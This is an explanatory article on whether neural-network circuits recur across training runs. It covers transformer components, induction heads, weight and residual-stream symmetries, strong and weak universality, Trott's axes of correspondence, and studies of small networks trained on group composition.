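# Whether knowledge of neural circuits carries over from one training run to the next

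## What a circuit is, and why retraining a model raises a problem

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. It takes numbers as input, uses the weights to multiply and add them through a series of layers, and produces an output such as a label for an image or a guess at the next word. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those mechanisms, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Much of their work is finding circuits, which are groups of connected parts inside a network that carry out an identifiable computation.

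A circuit describes one set of weights. Training a new model produces a new set, so a circuit's usefulness depends a good deal on how much of it reappears in the next model.

### Weights, training runs and seeds

Training a language model starts from random weights. The model reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After billions of tokens, the predictions become good. A training run is one complete training of a model from its starting weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each run went through 9 billion tokens of web text and set the values of about 124 million weights.

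Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. Changing the seed changes a model's starting weights and, in some set-ups, the order of its training text. To see how much of a model is due to chance, researchers change only the seed and keep the same data and architecture (the layout of layers and components). For example, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares nine versions of the small language model Pythia-14M trained on the same data with different seeds, using 154 snapshots of each taken during training.

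Training runs with different seeds often produce networks that predict about equally well but have very different weights. Some of these differences don't affect the computation. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer and rearranging the weights on either side to match leaves the network computing exactly what it did before. Other differences may reflect real differences in how the networks compute, and separating the two kinds requires a definition of when two networks contain the same circuit.

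### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. If *x* is the vector at some position before a layer, the vector afterwards is *x* + *a* + *m*, where *a* is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads and *m* is the output of its MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

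An attention head moves information from some positions in the text to others. At every position it computes a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors derived from the residual stream. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while the values determine what the head moves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these two halves are completely separable, which makes a head much easier to analyse.

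An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer does not move information between positions. It multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, but Elhage and colleagues had far less success with them than with attention heads, and their account of small transformers leaves them out. The best-understood circuits in language models are mostly made of attention heads, probably as much because MLP layers are hard to interpret as because of anything about the models.

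### Features and circuits

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations, the numbers it computes from an input, change with every input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers in a layer. Sometimes the direction corresponds to a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a computation.

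Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) developed these definitions in *Zoom In* by studying InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its early layers contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines. Each prefers curves at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Training rewarded InceptionV1 only for correct categories, so these curve detectors arose as a by-product.

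In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested in several ways whether the neurons they studied detect curves. Some artificial curves they drew raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for one neuron. When it fired strongly, the photograph reliably contained a curve. Its weak activations were harder to interpret. When the team weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output. They attributed the rest to noisy images and to their own labelling, since many pictures they had marked as curveless turned out to contain faint curves. That explanation is plausible, but the neuron's behaviour remains less certain at low activation than at high activation.

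The circuit lies in the weights that feed these neurons. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, and the weights from one of them to a full detector of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with the positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. The full detector adds up evidence for small arcs tangent to a larger one. Simpler detectors of the opposite orientation suppress it through negative weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand to follow this pattern, and its neurons responded to test curves much as the originals do. This is good evidence that the pattern is enough to produce a curve detector, but it leaves open whether another network would learn the same pattern.

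In language models, researchers often treat whole components such as attention heads, instead of features, as the parts of a circuit. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) counts both kinds of study as work on circuits.

### An induction head at work

The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer transformers without MLPs, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) later studied them in models of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

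Olsson and colleagues use the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". If each word and the full stop count as one token, the second "cat" is token nine, and the model has to predict token ten. This computation needs two attention heads in different layers.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and writes a record of that token into the residual stream. The vector at position three then encodes both its own token, "sat", and the previous token, "cat". In the later layer, the induction head computes its query at position nine from the current token, "cat", and its keys from the records that the previous-token head wrote. The key at position three therefore represents "cat", and the key at position four represents "sat". The query matches the key at position three, so the head attends there, copies "sat", and adds a vector at position nine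 that makes "sat" more probable as the next token. Once "sat" is at position ten, the query there matches the key at position four, and the head makes "on" more probable.

The scheme works less cleanly when the repetition reaches "the". Earlier in the text, "cat" followed "The" and "mat" followed "the", so a head that matched on one token and ignored capitals would split its attention between "cat" and "mat". Elhage and colleagues found that some two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that an induction head can match on more than one token.

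A single layer cannot do this, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and without an earlier head the vector at position three contains nothing about "cat". Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models, and those models showed little in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the preceding token, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning.

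An induction head can be built in more than one way. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm for models that store each token's position in the residual stream. Because weights are hard to trace in large models, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads there by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's probability. Two heads can pass this test through different mechanisms.

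### How researchers test a circuit

An attention pattern that looks right only suggests a circuit. Researchers test for one by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component, or part of the input, to see how the output changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers at various points in training, and in small attention-only models almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. They had no ablations for their largest models, where their evidence is mainly correlational. Ablation can also mislead. Removing most of the other heads seemed to improve in-context learning, apparently because the damage to ordinary prediction left more tokens that context could help predict. Bali and colleagues also note that transformers can contain backup circuitry that takes effect only when the main circuit fails, so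 a small change after an ablation does not show that the component was unused.

A more delicate test, activation patching, replaces a component's activations with those from another input. For example, a researcher can run the model on the cat text above and on a version that begins "The cat lay on the mat", then rerun it on the first text with the induction head's output at the last position replaced by its output from the second. If the prediction shifts from "sat" towards "lay", that head carries the information about which word came next. Patching keeps the rest of the model in nearly its normal state, whereas deleting a head can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

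Both tests depend on the researcher picking sensible parts to interfere with, and neurons are often poor candidates. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Attention heads can also have several unrelated roles. One way to find better parts is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. It converts the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which training pushes to zero, and then reconstructs the original vector from the few that remain. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the activations, a candidate feature that researchers can ablate or patch as they would a head.

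*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies the method to the curve neurons and reports additional curve features that a study of single neurons had missed. These were the most carefully examined family of neurons in the field, but the account of them was incomplete because it took the single neuron as its unit. Bali and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders do not learn one canonical set of concepts, even when they reconstruct the activations well.

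### The universality hypothesis

In 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third is the universality hypothesis.

Olah and colleagues had thin evidence for the hypothesis, and they called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects. Some such features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. All of this evidence came from the early layers of vision models. They suspected that the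 hypothesis was true, but said that further work was needed to learn whether these low-level features were the exception or the rule.

They also said that proper evidence would require a researcher to characterise several features closely and show that the same features recur in many models. Earlier work had found that separate networks contain neurons whose activations correlate strongly. This is suggestive but too weak, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would fire on many of the same pictures despite being different features. Evidence for shared circuits would also have to show that the same pattern of weights connects the features in each model.

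Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could continue even if universality proved false, but that the kind of research that made sense would depend on how far it held. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", describing each feature once and then recognising it in model after model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these "stop changing every year". If the truth lay in between, some lessons would carry over and others would need fresh work each time.

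Rai and colleagues observe that many studies of features and circuits used only toy or small models. If universality holds, their results would transfer to large models that nobody has examined, which would save a lot of work. Otherwise, researchers would have to study each task separately in each model.

### New weights and closed doors

One obstacle to reusing a circuit is that each training run produces new weights. Bali and colleagues ask whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads, and they observe that researchers rarely check a published circuit against a retrained copy of the model. They give the example of a circuit in a model trained on disease data. The circuit might seem to explain how the disease works, but if it disappears when the seed changes, it may have no bearing on the biology. The same doubt applies to a circuit offered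 as evidence that a model is safe.

The other obstacle is secrecy. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights and architecture anyone can download and run, from closed models, which outsiders can use only by sending text and reading the reply. Every test in this section requires access to activations, so outsiders cannot directly study a closed model's circuits. According to the paper, open weights are sometimes enough for such work, but researchers may also need the training data or code. The paper attributes the growing scarcity of information to commercial competition. A company can keep its interpretability methods private for the same reason, and others may then be unable to check even a published finding about its model.

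Each obstacle makes the other worse. If circuits reliably reappeared across training runs, outsiders could study an open-weight model in place of a closed one and expect much of what they found to hold in both. The less reliably circuits reappear, the less outsiders can learn this way, and the more they rely on what the laboratory that holds the weights is willing to show them.

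## What it means for two models to have the same circuit

A definition of "the same circuit" has to ignore weight differences that don't change the computation. Otherwise a network would not share a circuit with a copy of itself whose parts are in a different order.

### Different weights, identical output

Take a small network with two inputs and one output:

y = 2·ReLU(x1) + 3·ReLU(x2)

ReLU, a common non-linear function in MLP layers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network has two hidden units, each of which reads one input with a weight of 1. Unit A reads x1 and has an output weight of 2, and unit B reads x2 and has an output weight of 3. If x1 is 4 and x2 is 5, A contributes 8 and B contributes 15, so y is 23.

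If we swap the units so that B comes before A in the layer, the sum becomes 3·ReLU(x2) + 2·ReLU(x1), which is still 23 because the order of addition doesn't matter. The claim "the first hidden unit responds to x1" would now be false, although the network behaves exactly as before.

Next, double A's input weight and halve its output weight:

y = 1·ReLU(2·x1) + 3·ReLU(x2)

A's activation is now 8 instead of 4, but its contribution is still 8 and y is still 23. If x1 is negative, A contributes zero in both versions. The statement "A's activation is 4 on this input" is now false, though the model's behaviour again has not changed.

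*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rules. A hidden layer computes the sum over its units of *a*·σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *w* holds a unit's input weights, *b* is a constant, σ is the non-linear function and *a* holds the output weights. Reordering the units leaves the sum unchanged (permutation symmetry). So does multiplying a unit's *w* and *b* by any positive number α and dividing its *a* by α, provided that σ(α*z*) = α·σ(*z*) (positive-scaling symmetry). ReLU meets this condition, but GELU, the smooth function that GPT-2 uses, does not, so the order of GPT-2's MLP units is arbitrary but their scale is not.

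*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists less obvious changes that also preserve the output. One is to add a unit with any input weights and output weights of zero. The unit may respond clearly to some property of the input, but it contributes nothing to the output. Another is to duplicate a unit and halve the output weights of both copies. In the example, deleting A lowers y by 8, but after duplication, deleting one copy lowers it by only 4, so an ablation would give a different estimate of how much the unit matters. A network can also have weights that its data never exercise. If an input is always zero in the data, changing its weight affects the output only on new data where that input isn't zero.

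Mathematicians have partly worked out when such a list is complete. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), reordering and positive scaling are the only symmetries of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless two units switch on along exactly the same boundary, as duplicated units do. Deeper ReLU networks can have other "hidden" symmetries.

The order of attention heads is also arbitrary because a layer adds up their outputs, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains. Pythia-14M has six layers of four heads, so its heads can be arranged in 24 ways per layer, or about 191 million ways in total, without changing the model's output. Within each head, multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and the key matrix by the inverse transpose leaves every attention score the same, although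 some methods of encoding position restrict the choice of matrix. The individual numbers in a query vector therefore matter less than how well the query matches each key.

Layers cannot be freely reordered in this way. Each layer's input depends on the outputs of earlier layers, so swapping layer 2 with layer 5 would usually change the model's output.

### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream also has a symmetry. For example, if the stream at some position has just two coordinates, (3, 4), and a component reads it with the weights (2, 1), the component receives 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. If both vectors are rotated by 90 degrees, which sends any (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*), the stream becomes (−4, 3), the weights become (−1, 2), and the component still receives 10. If every component reads and writes in the rotated coordinates, every attention pattern and MLP activation stays the same, and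 only the coordinates of the stream differ.

*ARO* (2026) shows that the same rotation must be applied to all the weights that touch the residual stream, from the embeddings that start it, through every layer, to the final matrix that converts it into token scores. Rotating layer 3 alone would garble what that layer reads from the stream.

Whether the output stays exactly the same depends on normalisation, which rescales the stream before a component reads it. RMSNorm, in its simplest form, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. That quantity depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves. For example, (3, 4) and its rotation (−4, 3) both have length 5. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a 200-million-parameter model whose RMSNorm had a single scale factor. They applied a random rotation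 to every matrix that read from or wrote to the stream. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose on average by a tiny amount, which they attributed to rounding. Differences between random seeds were much larger.

The normalisation in released models usually also has a learned multiplier, or gain, for each coordinate. Suppose the gains in the example are 1 and 10. Ignoring the division, which is the same in both versions, (3, 4) becomes (3, 40), and a quarter turn of that is (−40, 3). If the stream turns first and the gains stay the same, (−4, 3) becomes (−4, 30), so the output changes. Swapping the two gains restores the output, because a quarter turn only swaps the coordinates and flips one sign. A 45-degree turn would mix the coordinates, and no choice of one gain per coordinate could then restore the output.

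Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves the general result that when no two coordinates share the same gains throughout the model, the only rotations or reflections an RMSNorm transformer permits are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, permits only reordering and flipping all the signs at once, because it also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which flipping a single sign would change. Sweeney applied permitted relabellings to seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and their output scores changed by at most about one ten-thousandth. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which LayerNorm does not permit, changed its scores by more than 100.

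These restrictions come more from how a model stores its weights than from the function it computes. Sweeney notes that multiplying the gains into the matrices that read the stream, and setting every gain to 1, restores the full freedom to rotate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes the same change for LayerNorm, which also moves the subtraction of the average into the neighbouring matrices. The rewritten model computes the same function as the original, and any rotation of its residual stream preserves that function.

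### Why training still favours some coordinates

In real models, a few coordinates of the residual stream carry values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of their model. From the mathematics alone, we would expect a feature to be equally likely to point in any direction and to be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

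They ruled out two likely causes of the outliers. The outliers persisted when they replaced LayerNorm with their single-scale RMSNorm, so LayerNorm's per-coordinate gains were not the cause. To test whether rounding was the cause, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and the outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers used but not in those of the stream itself. That left the optimiser, the algorithm that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights. Most language models are trained with Adam, which scales the change to each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. Adam therefore treats the coordinates in which the weights are stored as special. They considered this the most likely cause but said they had not proved it.

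In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps do not depend on the choice of coordinates. They measured excess kurtosis, a statistic that is near zero when no coordinate stands out and rises when a few are extreme. It passed 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive. It is convincing for that model, but they tested only one small model on very simple text.

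Adam favors coordinate axes in general, not any particular axis. It treats coordinates 17 and 203 alike, so which of them carries an outlier depends on the random starting weights. A second training run may well have outliers too, but at different coordinates.

### Which statements can carry over

"Layer 3, head 1 does X" can be a valid statement about one trained model, but it cannot carry over to a retrained one as written, because the head's number is only its position in a list. Trott (2025) makes this point about heads in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, noting that their order does matter in a few modified architectures. Other common kinds of statement have the same flaw, and each can be rewritten so that it can be tested on a new model.

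| Statement about one model | What is arbitrary in it | Form that might hold in another model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 1 attends to the previous token | The order of heads within a layer | Some head in an early layer attends to the previous token |
| Neuron 40 has an activation of 8 when the text contains a date | The order of neurons and, with ReLU, their scale | Some neuron is much more active on dates than on other text |
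| Coordinate 17 of the residual stream is an outlier | The order of coordinates | A few coordinates are far larger than the rest |
| The direction with these 768 values marks plural nouns | The rotation of the stream | Some direction marks plural nouns, at a given angle to the direction for singular nouns |

Angles appear in the last row because rotation changes every coordinate of a vector but leaves the angle between two vectors alone.

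The original wording can still apply when the new model is fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch, because fine-tuning continues from existing weights. Sweeney found that between 96.2 and 100 per cent of residual-stream coordinates kept their places in models descended from the same base. There is no reason to expect the numbering to match when training starts from new random weights.

Nothing so far implies that a retrained model is a relabelled copy of the first. Exact symmetries connect networks that give identical outputs on every input, and two training runs never quite produce such networks. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that separately trained transformers differ by approximately a random rotation, but this is an empirical claim that cannot be proved or disproved by algebra alone. A comparison should disregard the differences that the symmetries account for,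 and any that remain are real differences in mechanism.

### Strong and weak universality

Olah and colleagues hypothesized that "analogous" features and circuits form across models, but left open how similar they must be to count as analogous. Later writers split the hypothesis into a strong and a weak form. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines strong universality as separately trained models converging on the same internal representations. Under weak universality, they converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, which each model may encode in its own way. An earlier survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* by Bereska and Gavves (2024), states the strong form more broadly, as the claim that the same core features and circuits arise in all models trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques.

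Strong universality is false if read literally, since even a copy of a network with its units reordered has its numbers in a different order. The interesting version allows for such symmetries and holds that the representations match once the units are lined up and the streams are rotated to align. Weak universality allows the representations to differ in ways that no relabelling can remove. For example, two models might both add numbers by converting them into waves but use waves of different frequencies. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found roughly this pattern in small networks trained on algebra problems. The networks all used one family of circuits, but their representations differed.

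Barez and colleagues judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak form. The strong form has less support, mostly from scores that measure how similar two models' representations are, and recent studies have found those scores fragile. If only the weak form holds, even a complete account of one model might not describe the next, but it would show researchers what kind of mechanism to look for.

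### Trott's five kinds of correspondence

Strong and weak universality are the ends of a range, and most published claims lie somewhere between them. Trott, a cognitive scientist, draws on neuroscience to break this range down into five "axes of correspondence" for circuits. No two brains are identical, yet researchers generalise about types of brain cell by comparing their function, gene expression, connections and timing. Anyone who claims that two models share a circuit should specify the axes on which the circuits correspond.

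At the most basic level, two models have the same circuit if both contain heads that perform the same function, wherever those heads are. In an accompanying essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that link adjectives to their nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox". A retrained model would share this function if knocking out some of its own heads damaged its behaviour in a similar way.

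Position is where a circuit's components lie in the model. It can be relative, as in a claim that heads performing X sit halfway through the layers of every model, or absolute, as in a claim that they sit in layer 3. The two diverge when models differ in depth, because layer 3 is in the middle of a six-layer model but near the start of a 24-layer one.

Circuits in two models may also correspond by developing at the same point in training, as in the claim that heads performing X emerge after 2 billion tokens. Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits began to form between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training. Testing such a claim requires snapshots saved during training, which most developers do not release, whereas comparing position requires only the finished weights.

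Trott's category of relations covers how a component interacts with others, such as heads performing X appearing in the layer immediately after heads performing Y. The induction head fits this category because it depends on a previous-token head.

The last axis, which Trott calls configurational, is location in weight space or activation space. A claim on this axis would be that heads performing X always occupy a particular region of that space. This is the hardest of the five axes to make precise. Reordering, scaling and rotation all move a network to another point in weight space without changing what it does, so the claim is meaningful only if researchers first align the models or describe the region by properties that these changes preserve, such as angles. He offers the claim as an intuition and knows of no study that has tested it on induction heads.

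Induction heads match well across models on the other four axes. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training, and in a consistent relationship with previous-token heads. Most circuits have a more mixed record, and a circuit can match closely on one axis but not on another. In Trott's experiment on previous-token heads, for example, the heads' timing matched closely across retrained models, but their position matched much less well.

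### Does interpretability need findings that generalise?

One objection to comparing circuits across models is that interpretability describes individual models. Psychologists distinguish idiographic research, which aims to describe a particular case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. On an idiographic view, a researcher who maps a circuit in GPT-2 has learned something about GPT-2, and whether other models have the same circuit is a separate and less important question.

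Trott accepts that generalising is not a problem if interpretability aims only to explain individual models. But he argues that in practice the field aims at general claims. He cites the catalogue of features proposed by Olah and colleagues, which would also make interpretability work more tractable.

This is hard to dispute as a description of what researchers want, but it is a weaker reason to think they can have it, since the usefulness of a catalogue is no evidence that its entries recur across models. Some of the most pressing questions are also about individual models. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model does, and could learn this by studying that model alone, which automated tools may eventually make easier. But even then the company would probably start from hypotheses that came from other models, just as researchers now look for induction heads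 in a new language model without first having to rediscover them.

### Does function alone settle identity?

The other objection is that circuits are worth comparing across models, but only by what they do. On this view, if components in two models do the same thing, they are the same circuit, and the other four axes are irrelevant.

Trott concedes that function is the minimal standard, and probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. He argues that the other axes still provide further information. If two circuits perform the same function but form at different times, for example, researchers may be able to trace the difference in timing to another difference between the models, such as size. Agreement on several axes should also make researchers more confident that the match is real.

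A stronger reply is that "doing the same thing" is ambiguous. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the task of deciding whether a list of *n* numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to *n* exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another only checks for duplicates, which is enough if no number above *n* can occur. For three numbers, both accept [3, 1, 2] and reject [1, 2, 2]. They are different algorithms, but they agree on every input that the task allows. The difference would matter if the inputs changed to include a 4, because the sorting method would reject [1, 2, 4] and the duplicate check would accept it.

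Sun and Toneva wrote six such solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each, all at least 96 per cent accurate on lists of ten. They then tested whether a method that isn't given the solutions could tell them apart. The method produces variants of a model that keep its algorithm, and checks whether the model's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of another model. A score near 1 means that the comparison goes either way about equally often, so the two models probably share an algorithm. Pairs of different sorting solutions scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting solution scored 0.01. The method is promising, but it was tested under ideal conditions. The researchers knew that the variants shared an algorithm because of how they had made them, whereas in an ordinary language model someone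 must first work out which components lie outside the circuit and are safe to alter.

Trott's biological comparison suggests how much circuits with the same function can differ in mechanism. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern of bursts from a small group of neurons that controls part of a lobster's stomach. They simulated a simplified circuit of three model neurons and seven synapses, trying five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which gave 20,250,000 circuits. Of these, 452,516 (about 2.2 per cent) counted as pyloric because they matched recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst. Some pairs of these produced nearly indistinguishable rhythms although the strengths of their synapses and membrane currents differed at least threefold.

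However, the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron was weak in nearly every successful circuit, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of them. It is also weak in real lobsters. The other six synapses ranged over the full set of strengths. Someone who measured all seven strengths in one successful circuit would have found only one that generally carried over to other successful circuits, and could not have known which one it was.

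Calabrese (2018), in *Inconvenient Truth to Principle of Neuroscience*, describes the finding as a broadly accepted principle, but Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can show that real animals differ in this way. The same doubt applies to neural networks. Prinz and colleagues tried every combination on a grid, while training reaches only some of the weights that would work, and it might arrive at similar ones each time. The comparison is also imperfect because each lobster has one LP neuron, which a biologist can find and name in the next animal. A transformer has no such landmark within a layer, so anyone comparing two models must also work out which parts correspond.

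Biologists can expose hidden differences of this sort by disturbing a circuit, for instance by injecting current. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that circuits that look identical in normal operation can respond differently to such a disturbance. Ablation and activation patching are the equivalent for neural networks. The objection becomes much more persuasive if "function" includes how a circuit responds to interventions as well as its ordinary output, because the other axes would add little if two circuits broke in the same ways under many interventions. Evidence of shared function seldom meets that standard. Trott, for example, measured only where his previous-token heads attended, and he says that this does not establish what they do.

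## Small networks retrained on arithmetic

Networks trained on a single arithmetic operation allow much stricter tests than language models do of whether separate training runs produce the same circuits. The task is known exactly, and a researcher can check every possible input. Addition modulo 59, where sums wrap around to 0 at 59, has only 3,481 input pairs. Mathematicians have also worked out the structure of these operations, so a researcher can compare a network's activations with exact formulas. Training also takes little compute. All the runs in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), including 15 seeds, take about 32 hours on one laptop graphics processor.

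### Combining permutations

For *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on group composition. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S5, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

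*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a network that learns to complete the multiplication table of the group S5. It trains on a random 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs and must fill in the other 8,640. Networks of this kind often memorise the training pairs first and start to answer the rest correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking.

Chughtai and his co-authors explained the trained networks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For addition modulo 5, it can assign to each number *t* a rotation of the plane by 72·*t* degrees. The numbers 3 and 4 then become rotations by 216 and 288 degrees. Doing both turns the plane by 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees. This is the rotation for 2, which is 3 + 4 modulo 5.

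S5 has several representations that don't break down into smaller ones. The simplest useful one, the sign representation, assigns +1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. It narrows down the answer but can't identify it. The standard representation gives each rearrangement a different four-by-four matrix.

In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and then scores each candidate answer *c* by multiplying the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and summing the diagonal entries. If *c* is correct, the two matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. In the example of 3 + 4, this sum is 2 for the right answer, 0.62 for the answers 1 and 3, and −1.62 for 0 and 4.

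In the network the team studied most closely, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores cut the network's loss on test pairs by 70 per cent, so the rest was mostly noise.

### What recurred and what varied

The team repeated the analysis on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each. In every case, a few representations explained more than 93 per cent of the variance in both the input and output matrices. They concluded that all the networks ran the same algorithm.

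The choice of representations was much less stable. Across 50 seeds on S5 with the same architecture, most networks learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned others as well or instead. The number of representations also varied, and transformers consistently used fewer than MLPs despite having more parameters. The order of learning differed between runs too, although the sign representation generally came first. The team therefore took the result as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

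The team had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but this was only roughly true. Networks often learned representations with five-by-five matrices, and they learned the standard representation far more often than another of the same size. The team concluded that the choice of representation was somewhat arbitrary.

### One set-up, three explanations

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the rearrangements of six objects. They found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons test whether the answer belongs to a particular set of rearrangements, called a coset, rather than multiplying matrices. For example, one neuron's input is zero when the combined rearrangement puts object 1 in place 5, and usually non-zero otherwise. Twenty-five such tests, one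 for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

More than 99 per cent of the neurons fitted this description to some degree. On this account, only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, so the networks should work at least as well if ReLU, which discards negative inputs, is replaced by the absolute value. When Stander and his co-authors made the change, accuracy rose to 100 per cent and the loss fell. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the output scores match the earlier formula because counting shared cosets produces a similar pattern.

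Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. In Wu and colleagues' account, a representation permutes a small set of vectors. For the standard representation of S5, the set has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors.

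They tested this by checking whether the explanation could be used to guarantee a network's accuracy without running every input. A program used the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network, checked the copy, and calculated how far the real network could differ from it. Of 100 networks trained on S5, the test guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 and gave no useful guarantee for about half. Many of the latter had identifiable defects, such as missing pairs of vectors. The same test with the coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network.

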